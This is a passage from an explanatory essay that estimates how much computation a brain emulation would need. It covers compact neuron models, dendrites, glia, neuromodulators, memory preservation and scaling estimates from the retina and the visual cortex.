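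This model reached an AUC of 0.991, the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had treated as good enough, with 53,000 trainable parameters instead of about 10 million. A second version, the Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses along 45 artificial branches and needs 8,104 parameters. Spieler and colleagues reduced the Branch-ELM to 5,329 parameters with an AUC of 0.9915.

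Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, so the published sizes give new totals for the brain.

| Model of the layer-5 cell | Parameters | Spike AUC | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 10^11 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 0.991 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 |
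| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 0.991 | 10^8 | 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | over 0.991 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^17 |

Most of the 2 × 10^21 therefore came from the choice of network, not from the cell. Even 10^18 is probably too high, because the table counts operations for every input at every millisecond. In the Branch-ELM, all inputs fade at the same rate, so a program can keep one running total for each branch and add to it only when a spike arrives. The smallest version then needs about 4,600 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

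Treating every neuron as a large pyramidal cell also makes little sense, because most neurons outside the cortex are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few short dendrites. Shapira and colleagues put the human cortex at about 16 billion neurons, which would need 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s at this rate.

Spieler and colleagues also fitted an integrate-and-fire neuron to the same data. It did much worse, with an AUC of 0.912, which suggests that a point neuron leaves out much of what this cell does. They also found that the ELM neuron needs its hidden layer and at least 10 to 20 stored numbers. The cell therefore seems more complicated than a point neuron but far less complicated than a seven-layer network.

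The Branch-ELM's advantage might not carry over to other cells, because its branches rely on neighbouring inputs in the data usually sitting next to each other on the same dendrite. The model does worse when that order is lost. Using it to simulate a whole brain would require knowing where each synapse is, which a detailed scan could show.

### Human cells and newer models

All these figures come from a model of a rat neuron. Shapira and colleagues report that artificial networks of every depth tested matched a human pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3 less well than they matched the equivalent rat cell. The human cell is evidently harder to imitate, but the comparison doesn't show how many parameters the best compact model of it would have. Extra synapses alone would add little computation. Each input to a Branch-ELM feeds three or four overlapping branches, so even 30,000 extra synapses,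 each receiving one spike a second, would add about 100,000 FLOP/s to the millions that the rest of the model needs.

Several groups have since built fast substitutes for detailed neuron models. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a physical model of the cell body in which a small neural network supplies the current that would have come from the dendrites. It closely matched a detailed model of a hippocampal cell and ran up to ten times faster. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) presents a single network for all the modelled neurons of one genetically defined human cell type. An earlier network, NOBLE, covered one neuron at a time and was several orders of magnitude faster than solving the detailed model's equations.

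Neurons of the same type also respond differently to the same current. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) accounts for this by predicting a range of possible voltages instead of one, though its model is still slower than NOBLE. Both models provide little information about dendrites because their input is injected current, not spikes at thousands of separate synapses. The studies measure speed, which depends on the hardware, so they don't provide a new estimate in FLOPs.

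Older work suggests that crude models of dendrites can be fairly accurate. Poirazi and colleagues found in 2003 that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in the response of a detailed pyramidal cell model, compared with 82% for a one-layer network. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of another detailed cell model with over 90% accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying a single nonlinear function (one whose output isn't proportional to its input). In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, Collins (2019) argues that even an insect emulation needs realistic dendrites, but accepts that simplified models like those from Ujfalussy's group might provide them.

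### The tree-structure argument

Dario Amodei suggested a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. In many models, a dendrite adds up the inputs on one stretch of branch and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more of these functions than there are inputs.

Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear function. A point neuron needs 1,000 additions and one function, which makes 1,010 FLOPs. Now divide the inputs among 10 dendritic subunits with 100 inputs each:

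10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The last two terms cover adding up the 10 results at the cell body and applying a final function. The cell can now do more interesting things with only 11% more computation. Even with one subunit per input, the total is about 12 times the point neuron's.

But this calculation counts an addition for each of the 1,000 inputs at every time step, while Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts operations only when a spike arrives. If each input receives one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond across all 1,000, so the neuron needs one addition per millisecond instead of 1,000. The work of computing the nonlinear functions stays the same if the program has to compute them every millisecond.

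| Dendritic subunits | FLOPs per millisecond, charging for every input | FLOPs per millisecond, charging for arriving spikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,120 | 121 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 1,111 |
| 1,000 | 12,010 | 11,011 |

With 100 subunits, the dendrites multiply the computation by about 100 instead of 2. The program could skip subunits that have had no recent input, but NMDA currents last long enough to limit how much computation this saves. If a subunit has 10 inputs that each fire about once a second, and each spike's effect lasts 70 milliseconds, about half of the subunits are active at any moment. If each input fires only 0.1 times a second, about 7% are active.

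The argument still sets a useful upper limit. A brain of 10^11 neurons with 100 subunits each needs about 10^17 FLOP/s, which is the top of Carlsmith's range for firing decisions. Several of the experts he consulted thought a few subunits would be enough, and Stephen Baccus recalled an estimate of about five. The limit would not hold if the functions took a lot of computation, or if signals travelled back and forth between branches many times. Spikes also travel back from the cell body into the dendrites. Shaul Druckmann, who studies how neurons compute, was not convinced by the argument.

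### How accurate a neuron model has to be

An AUC of 0.991 is an arbitrary target. A lower target would allow a model that uses less computation, so how much a neuron needs depends on which errors matter to the rest of the brain.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain mainly uses the rate at which a neuron fires or the exact times of its spikes. A neuron usually responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and if the number of spikes varies less than their timing, the number is the more reliable signal. In a large simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman, changing one spike among millions altered the whole pattern of firing within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that changes when spikes occur, so they probably don't depend on the exact time of every spike. But some sensory cells time their spikes to within a millisecond. Carlsmith guesses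 that rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

A common compromise is to require a model's errors to be no larger than the neuron's own variation between trials. Naud and colleagues tried this in 2014 with a two-compartment model of a layer-5 cell in a dish, injecting noisy current into both the cell body and the main dendrite. The model's spikes coincided with the cell's 50% of the time, or 72% after correcting for the cell's own variation between trials. Models had reached 76% when current went only into the cell body.

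For natural images, the best evidence comes from the retina. Markus Meister reported a correlation of about 80% between a retinal cell's responses to a film and the predictions of a simple model, which took a weighted sum of the light and applied one nonlinear function. The cell's own responses to repeats of the film correlated at 85% to 90%, so the model came close to the limit set by the cell's own variability. But the retina lacks some of the dendritic effects that make pyramidal cells hard to predict.

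Using variation between trials as the standard has two problems. Apparent noise may be a response to something the experimenter didn't control, such as how alert the animal was. An average score also treats all errors as equal, so a model could score well and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes, as Baccus pointed out.

The layer-5 networks had to meet a stricter standard than any of these. Hay's model has no internal noise, so the same input always produces the same spikes, and the networks had to predict each one to the millisecond. A real cell could not repeat its own response that precisely, because its synapses release neurotransmitter at random. Even the Branch-ELM may therefore use more computation than is needed to simulate a real neuron.

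The error could also go the other way, because nobody knows how accurate the detailed model is. Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that researchers have no reliable way to measure how a real neuron responds to a chosen pattern of input across its dendrites. Random input may also be a poor guide to what happens in a living brain. Dendritic effects are often stronger when neighbouring synapses receive spikes at about the same time, which happens only by chance when spikes arrive independently.

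### Hard to predict, but is it computing?

Even if only a large network can predict a neuron's behaviour, the neuron can't necessarily do what the network does. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. Some of the neuron's complexity may be a side effect of how cells work, and the rest of the brain may ignore it or average it out.

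Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, which is to teach a single pyramidal neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves say that learning would change only the synapses, which correspond to the network's input weights, and leave the deeper layers fixed. Training an ordinary seven-layer network can change every layer.

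Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, trained a detailed model of a layer-5 cell to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two groups. They used the learning rule of the perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron. This shows that a realistic cell can classify patterns as a perceptron does, despite its complicated dendrites, but it doesn't show that the cell can do much more.

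ELM neurons can do harder tasks. One with 186,000 parameters learned to add two spoken digits, and others could tell whether a path connects two dots in an image of 16,000 pixels. These models had far more parameters than the 53,000 needed to match the pyramidal cell. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real neurons from these results, partly because they trained the models with a method that biologists don't think cells can use.

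Some dendritic computation is clearly useful, but replacing it may take few operations. A few simple units can compute exclusive-or, for example. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects, and researchers think its dendrites and cell body together multiply two signals using their logarithms. A compartment model might use billions of FLOPs per second to reproduce how the membrane does this, but a program that only has to make a robot jump in time could do each multiplication with one FLOP.

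## Chemistry, glia and molecules: what can be left out

While Ruth answers her questions, her neurons exchange spikes, and some also release chemicals that change how thousands of other cells respond. Her glial cells pass waves of calcium to one another, and her cells use their genes to make new proteins. Most brain models include only the spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions, particular proteins, glia and neuromodulators among the features whose importance researchers still understand poorly.

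Three questions help to decide how much computation a process of this kind needs:

- Does changing the process change behaviour? If blocking it makes no difference to anything the animal does, a model can leave it out.
- Can a few variables summarise its effect? A neuron may respond to the amount of dopamine around it, whatever the position of each molecule.
- How often does the program have to update those variables? A voltage can change within a fraction of a millisecond, but a hormone level may take minutes.

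A process can have a large effect on behaviour and still take little computation to simulate. A hormone that makes Ruth irritable all afternoon changes much of what she says, but a single number updated once a minute might represent it well enough.

### Scale separation

A model can summarise small events only where the brain has scale separation, meaning that small and large events differ so much in size, speed or energy that the large ones don't depend on the details of the small ones. Lasers have scale separation, and digital computers have it by design. A computer's currents vary continuously, but each circuit treats one range of voltages as a 1 and another as a 0, so small errors disappear at every step.

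Turbulent water has no such gap between scales. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, and a change in a tiny eddy can eventually alter a large one, so predicting the exact flow requires calculating eddies of every size.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the brain might have a gap between single molecules and concentrations, in addition to the possible gap at the synapse. They think it less likely that a model could stop at minicolumns, narrow columns of cortical neurons that may act as units. If the brain has no gap, a model at any level will lack some of the causes of its next state. Such a model could still usefully simulate particular phenomena, but it could not be an emulation.

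That would rule out exact prediction, but perhaps not much else. Engineers calculate the drag on a wing with models that average over the smallest eddies, because they only need to know the force. Similarly, Ruth's emulation doesn't have to repeat her exact words, so it may be enough to get the statistics of small events right.

### The argument from noise

The case for using statistics in this way has four premises:

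1. Heat makes the brain's molecules move and react at random.
2. Brains behave normally whichever of these random events happen to occur.
3. Replacing the events with others that have the same statistics would therefore keep a brain within its normal range of behaviour.
4. A computer can draw random numbers with the right statistics far more cheaply than it can simulate the molecules.

If all four are true, a brain model doesn't need any detail smaller than the noise.

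The energy of random thermal motion, about 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, gives a rough idea of how small that is. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model can usually ignore energy differences smaller than this thermal energy. They allow exceptions for parts of a cell that are isolated from the rest, and for events too fast for the heat to spread.

Because of noise, a digital computer can also simulate an analog brain without representing its signals exactly. Storing a continuous quantity in M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit. With 12 bits, a program can divide a range of 100 millivolts into steps of 24 microvolts. Electrodes in brain tissue pick up background noise of tens of microvolts, so finer steps would probably add nothing.

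A model can't always average the noise away, though. Dendritic spines hold so few molecules of some kinds that a single random reaction can set off a chain of others, and a chance event can also switch a gene on. A model that used averages would vary less than a brain does. It might also work less well, because noise helps some sense organs detect faint signals.

Experiments on single neurons seem to contradict the premise that brains behave normally whichever random events occur. Houweling and Brecht, whom Sandberg and Bostrom cite, trained rats to lick when they sensed electrical stimulation of the cortex. Making just one neuron fire repeatedly sometimes made them lick. If one neuron can change a decision, a random molecular event that makes that neuron fire could change it too.

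But the argument only requires the model's decision to stay within the animal's normal range. A chance spike occasionally makes the rat lick, so a model that occasionally licks for the same reason is still within that range. The experiment is stronger evidence against models that average over groups of neurons, since they contain no single cell that could change the decision.

A harder problem is knowing the right statistics. The random draws have to match both how often each event happens and how events depend on one another. If two neighbouring synapses tend to release neurotransmitter at the same time, a program that draws the releases independently will lose this correlation, which the dendrite may be able to detect. Sandberg and Bostrom see no evidence for hidden patterns of this kind that matter to the brain, but they can't rule them out.

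The argument also applies only to random events, so it does not justify leaving out a chemical signal that rises and falls with what the animal is doing.

### Signals that bypass the synapses

Larval zebrafish swim along with a moving scene to hold their position. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* reports an experiment on fish held still in a gel, with their tails free and a moving pattern projected beneath them. Part of the time, the pattern responded to each swim as if the fish had moved forward, and the rest of the time it didn't respond. When swimming has no effect, neurons in the hindbrain release norepinephrine, a neuromodulator, and the fish stops swimming. The norepinephrine acts through astroglia, a type of glial cell, so a simulated fish with only neurons and synapses might keep swimming.

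*A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* tests the role of glia more directly. Zebrafish change how they breathe and swim when oxygen runs low. The researchers genetically disrupted signalling inside the astroglia and found that this coping behaviour depended on that signalling. According to the review *More Than Mortar*, fly larvae also need a chemical relay through their astrocytes, a type of glia, to follow chemical trails and to startle normally.

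Neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that many neurons release, can matter too. Crabs have a slow stomach rhythm for chewing, and *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* attributes the rhythm's ability to continue in warmer water to increased peptide release.

These experiments make it hard to justify leaving out neuromodulators and glia. Sandberg and Bostrom already thought in 2008 that modelling all neuromodulation was probably crucial. Biologists then knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. The human genome encodes about 800 receptors of the main type that detects them, half of which serve the senses. Sandberg and Bostrom expected researchers to find about 50 more transmitters, based on the number of these receptors that had no known matching molecule.

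Chemical concentrations differ from place to place in the brain, so a model would need more than one number per chemical. Simulations of dopamine suggest that other cells can detect a single release up to 20 micrometres away, and that half of the dopamine is gone after 100 milliseconds. Nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes, travels 100 to 200 micrometres. A model could therefore divide the brain into small cubes and store one concentration per chemical in each. It wouldn't need to update these concentrations often, nor the calcium signals in glia, which take seconds or longer.

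Measuring these signals may be harder than computing them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that available sensors cover only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals known in the animals they reviewed.

Gap junctions are channels that join two cells directly and let current flow between them at an electrical synapse. In the stomach circuits of crabs and lobsters, they link three pacemaker neurons so closely that the cells burst together. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated this circuit with one model neuron in place of all three, so in this case the junctions made the model smaller. If a junction links cells that behave differently, the program has to calculate the current between them at every time step, because current can flow even when neither cell spikes.

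Active neurons also produce electric fields, which can make their neighbours slightly easier or harder to excite. In 2019, Chiang and colleagues cut a slice of mouse hippocampus in two and pushed the halves back together. Slow waves of activity still crossed the cut, although no axons or synapses connected the halves. Sandberg and Bostrom expect such effects to stay local, since the fluid between cells and the insulation around many axons weaken them in most of the brain. The fields can be calculated from currents that a detailed model already includes, so adding them wouldn't require a better scan.

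Gene expression matters more for learning than for remembering. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites experiments with drugs that stop cells from making proteins. Animals that received the drug during training or soon afterwards had trouble forming the memory, but those that received it six or more days later remembered as well as before. Ruth could probably describe her childhood without making any new proteins. Gene transcription is also slow, and Carlsmith notes that biologists call it "rapid" when it takes minutes.

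Some round assumptions show how much computation these processes might add. The cubes in the table are 10 micrometres wide.

| Process | What the program tracks | Updates per second | FLOP per update | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators | 200 chemicals in 1.4 × 10^12 cubes | 20 | 10 | 6 × 10^16 |
| Glia | 100 compartments in each of 10^11 cells | 10 | 100 | 10^16 |
| Gap junctions | 5 × 10^11 junctions, ten per neuron | 1,000 | 4 | 2 × 10^15 |
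| Electric fields | The field in 1.4 × 10^12 cubes | 1,000 | 100 | 10^17 |
| Gene expression | 20,000 genes in each of 1.7 × 10^11 cells | 1/60 | 10 | 6 × 10^14 |

Together these come to about 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is negligible compared with a compartment model of every neuron but 200 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the brain's tasks. His guess that other signalling adds little therefore holds only if a coarser model is enough, which seems plausible for most of the brain. With cubes 50 micrometres wide, modelling neuromodulators and electric fields takes 125 times less computation.

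Gene expression needs the least computation in the table but the most memory. Storing one byte per gene per cell takes 3,400 terabytes, several times what a simple model needs for its synapses.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Even when a model has to include a process, it may not need exact values for it. Prinz and colleagues tested this on the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron in the lobster's stomach circuit fire bursts in turn. The cycle repeats about every one and a half seconds.

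The model had three neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell at an almost fixed voltage. There were also five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, with different mixtures of ion channels. Prinz and colleagues simulated every combination:

5^6 × 6^4 = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of these produced bursts in the right order. A stricter test compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 were within the normal range. Some of these circuits had almost identical rhythms even though the strengths of their synapses differed severalfold. Only one of the seven synapses had to be weak in nearly every working circuit. The other six could have any strength in the tested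 range if the rest of the circuit suited it.

Many settings work, so a model that only has to produce the rhythm doesn't need to copy the settings of any particular lobster. But almost 98% of the combinations failed the strict test, so a modeller who measured different synapses in different animals could easily end up with a circuit that doesn't work, even if every measurement was accurate.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. Measurements have since made large differences between animals more believable. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports that ion channel genes vary two- to sixfold within a single type of neuron among crustaceans whose rhythms look almost the same.

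These hidden differences appear when conditions change. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built 36 versions of the model that all kept the rhythm going from 10 to 25°C, as a crab does. Above that range the models broke down at different temperatures and in different ways, with some falling silent and others firing irregularly.

They also removed one type of ion current at a time. Without a particular potassium current, one model lost its rhythm at 10°C but was almost normal at 25°C. When another model lost a different potassium current, it slowed down at 10°C and stopped firing at 25°C. For most types of current, about half of the models responded differently at the two temperatures.

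A modeller who tested that second model only at 10°C might have left out the potassium current to save computation. So before leaving out a process, a modeller has to check whether it affects behaviour under any of the conditions the model will be used to simulate, not just normal ones.

Real crabs show the same pattern. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, bathed 15 dissected stomach circuits in increasingly acidic and alkaline fluid. The rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, even though pH changes in this range affect many ion channels. At pH 5.5, some circuits fell silent while others continued. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, found that the rhythm broke down at lower temperatures when the pH was also extreme.

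A circuit's history can leave hidden differences too. After exposure to high levels of potassium, crab neurons may return to activity that looks normal, then respond differently to the next exposure. *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit* calls this a "cryptic" memory because normal recordings don't reveal it.

An emulation of Ruth could have the same weakness. It might pass for her on an ordinary day but behave quite differently from how she would with a fever or after starting a new medicine. Her family couldn't detect this by questioning it under normal conditions. A machine that only has to match human abilities doesn't have this problem, because it can use any settings that work.

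Ruth's own settings would have to come from measurements of her brain, and a map of her synapses might not provide the most important ones. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the crustacean circuit's rhythm tolerated changes in synapses better than changes in the cells' own ion channels. An ordinary electron microscope scan barely shows those channels.

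### Proteins, microtubules and quantum effects

Some estimates go down to individual molecules. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued that proteins should count as processors alongside neurons, and estimated the brain's computation at 10^21 operations per second. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project to simulate brain tissue in detail, estimated that a molecular simulation of the whole brain in real time would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

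Proteins can process information. Single-celled organisms find food and avoid danger without any neurons, and proteins inside a synapse help determine whether it becomes stronger. But much of what proteins do keeps the cell alive and has no effect on the signals it sends, so counting every protein as a processor gives too high a number. The signalling that does matter is often slow. Carlsmith cites a review by Bhalla, who writes that many chemical computations in synapses take seconds and allows about a million of them per second for each neuron. The total for 10^11 neurons is 10^17 per second, 10,000 times less than Thagard's figure.

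Markram's number is an estimate of what one kind of simulation would take, not evidence that reproducing Ruth's memories or abilities requires simulating every molecule. Showing that would require a case in which a simulation using concentrations and random draws gets the behaviour wrong and one that tracks individual molecules gets it right.

Counting computation in microtubules, the thin protein tubes that give cells their shape and carry materials around inside them, gives even higher estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom report a calculation by Tuszynski that puts the computation in the brain's microtubules at 10^28 FLOP/s. They find it odd that a brain with so much computing power inside each cell would need so many cells, since neurons use a lot of energy. Other cells in the body also contain microtubules, which makes it less likely that microtubules have a special role in thought.

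The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that the brain relies on quantum effects, which Hameroff looks for in microtubules. If this were true, an ordinary computer might be useless for simulating a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain has 10^16 microtubules. If each held one quantum bit and all of them were linked, an ordinary computer would have to track about 2 to the power of 10^16 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the universe. If only microtubules within the same neuron were linked, an emulation would need 10^11 quantum computers of about 130,000 quantum bits each.

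The main objection to quantum computing in the brain is that the brain is too warm and wet for the necessary quantum states to last. Tegmark calculated that interactions with their surroundings destroy these states in neurons within 10^-20 to 10^-13 seconds. Even the longest of these times is about ten billion times shorter than a spike. Hameroff and others replied that the cell might protect the states for longer. That is possible, but such protection would only allow quantum computing in the brain, without showing that it happens. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence for quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry, and nothing the brain does that seems to need them. A model can include the chemistry as reaction rates.

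### What has to last for a memory to last

Some heart operations require surgeons to stop the patient's circulation. They first cool the body until the brain's electrical activity stops. According to *Structural brain preservation*, this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality, and some avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold also kept their memories.

Long-term memories therefore can't depend on neurons firing without interruption. Someone who scanned Ruth's brain could ignore which cells were active and their voltages, and start the simulation from a resting state. She would probably lose her memory of the time just before the scan, since recent memories seem to depend more on continuing activity.

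Freezing experiments go further, because they stop almost all molecular movement. Worms that learned something before researchers froze them still responded to it after thawing. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by a researcher who did the experiment, cautions that nobody has independently replicated it and that the worm has only about 300 neurons.

Cooling doesn't show which structures hold the memory, because synapses, ion channels and proteins all survive it. But dendritic spines on mature neurons in the hippocampus can disappear in the cold and return in the same places when the tissue warms. Something else in the cells must preserve their positions, so a scan that recorded only the spines could miss it.

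The evidence from cooling also does not reduce the number of operations needed per second, because it concerns the state in which the simulation starts. Once it is running, the program still has to calculate voltages and spikes.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors asked 312 neuroscientists how the brain stores long-term memories. About 70% agreed that it does so mainly through lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. This gives only limited support to fairly simple models, because the same group did not agree on the smallest features that matter. A majority thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, though most thought it could ignore the arrangement of atoms inside them.

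The two majorities may be compatible. The strength of a synapse depends partly on how many receptors it has, so measuring that strength might require counting molecules. The model could then store the strength as a single number. Molecular detail would make the scan harder without adding anything to the computation.

Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists contacted for the survey responded, so the percentages may not represent the field. Respondents also disagreed widely about the chance that a perfectly preserved brain would still contain readable memories. Their median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

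They gave a median chance of 40% that someone could in theory use an animal's preserved brain, along with recordings from other members of its species, to build an emulation with that animal's memories. With recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62%. Many of them evidently think, as Koene does, that some information about a brain can be learned only from its activity.

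## Estimating from function: retina, visual cortex and artificial systems

Estimates that count synapses, compartments or molecules depend on having picked the right parts to count. What Carlsmith calls the functional method avoids that choice. It takes a part of the brain whose job a machine already does, notes how much computation the machine uses, and scales up:

FLOP/s for the whole brain = machine's FLOP/s ÷ share of the brain that does the same job

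If a program needs 10^10 FLOP/s to do the work of a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain would need 10^13 FLOP/s by this method. The method requires a program that does the same job as the tissue and an estimate of the tissue's share of the brain, but it doesn't require knowing whether dendrites, glia or anything else in the tissue does the work. As with Carlsmith's other methods, the result is an amount of computation that is probably enough, not a minimum.

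### Moravec's retina

The retina is a convenient place to start, because it is physically separate from the rest of the brain and neuroscientists know much of what it does. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of other neurons to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Moravec (1998) treated each of these axons as reporting on one patch of the image, where it detects an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

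10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1980s he scaled the same retina figure by the number of neurons and got a different total, 10^13. He later switched to volume because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are built too differently to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

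Even the weight of the retina is uncertain. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar estimated 0.4 grams. With Sarpeshkar's figure, the brain is about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina, and Moravec's estimate of the brain's computation falls from 10^14 to 4 × 10^12.

The 10^9 estimate is also incomplete, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. A program that did all this would need more than 100 instructions per patch, though Moravec's figures don't show how many more.

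### Predicting the retina's spikes

More recent models are designed to reproduce the spikes that ganglion cells send to the brain. Carlsmith considers two artificial networks built to do this for natural images.

In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict the responses of salamander retinal ganglion cells. Its predictions correlated with the responses at more than 0.7, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the cells themselves. Predicting one cell's responses for one second takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP, mostly in the first layer, which processes the image and can be shared among many cells. If the network predicts 2,500 cells together, each requires about 10^7 FLOP/s. At that rate, a retina with a million ganglion cells requires about 10^13 FLOP/s.

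That last step is weakly supported. Carlsmith chose 2,500 cells per run of the network because the input image has that many pixels, and he admits he doesn't have a clear grip on how to pick the number. A typical experiment records only 5 to 15 cells, and if each run covered ten, the same calculation would give 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the retina, 200 times as much.

In 2017, Batty and colleagues used a two-layer recurrent network to model the responses of primate retinal cells, and captured about 80% of the explainable variance. The network needs about 10^5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds of activity. If each cell requires its own run of the network, simulating the whole retina would take about 10^14 FLOP/s.

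The table scales all three retina estimates up to the brain, using Carlsmith's rounded factors.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander network's 10^13 | From the primate network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
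| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The choice of basis can change the total by a factor of 1,000. If computation mostly happens when spikes reach synapses, as Carlsmith assumes in his budget, synapses are the natural basis, and they give the highest totals. But synapses in the retina may be more active than those elsewhere. Using energy as the basis would account for that, although the retina uses some of its energy to detect light, which isn't computation.

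The estimate depends even more on which of the retina's tasks is counted. Reproducing its spikes, rather than just detecting edges and motion, raises the estimate by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 before any scaling. Carlsmith finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would add so much, and suspects that the networks use more computation than the retina's task requires. His best evidence is that some image classifiers use about as many FLOP/s as the salamander network, even though they process much larger images and identify whole objects as well as detecting edges. Models of the layer-5 pyramidal cell give another reason for doubt, since later ones matched the cell's spikes with about two thousand times less computation than the first network.

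The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. It has fewer feedback loops than the cortex, probably learns less, and does one specialised set of jobs, so scaling up from it could underestimate the brain's computation. Moravec thought it might instead lead to an overestimate, because the retina may have evolved to do more computation than average tissue, given how much vision matters to survival. Several of the retina experts Carlsmith consulted were fairly comfortable with scaling up from it. Carlsmith still treats the high totals as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

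### Naming what is in a picture

For the visual cortex, Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per image, it gets the right label about 95% of the time, as did a person who took a similar test. The network uses 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s.

Some evidence suggests that such networks and the visual cortex do related things. Units in the networks' early layers respond to lines and edges at particular angles, as do cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes. Cadena and colleagues found in 2019 that a network trained only to classify pictures could explain 51.6% of the explainable variance in the spikes of monkey V1 cells, compared with 49.8% for a network trained on the spikes themselves.

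The explainable variation, meaning the part that depends on the picture, is a small share of the total. The picture accounted for more than 15% of the variation in spiking in only about half of the 307 recorded cells, and in those cells it accounted for 28% on average. Predicting half of that 28%, in half of the cells, accounts for about 7% of V1's activity. Much of the rest depends on other things. In mice, for example, V1 activity also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze.

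Carlsmith therefore had to guess how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into the kind of classification the network does, and how much more computation the network would need to classify as well as a person.

| Share of capacity | Share of the whole brain | Extra computation needed | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
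| 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
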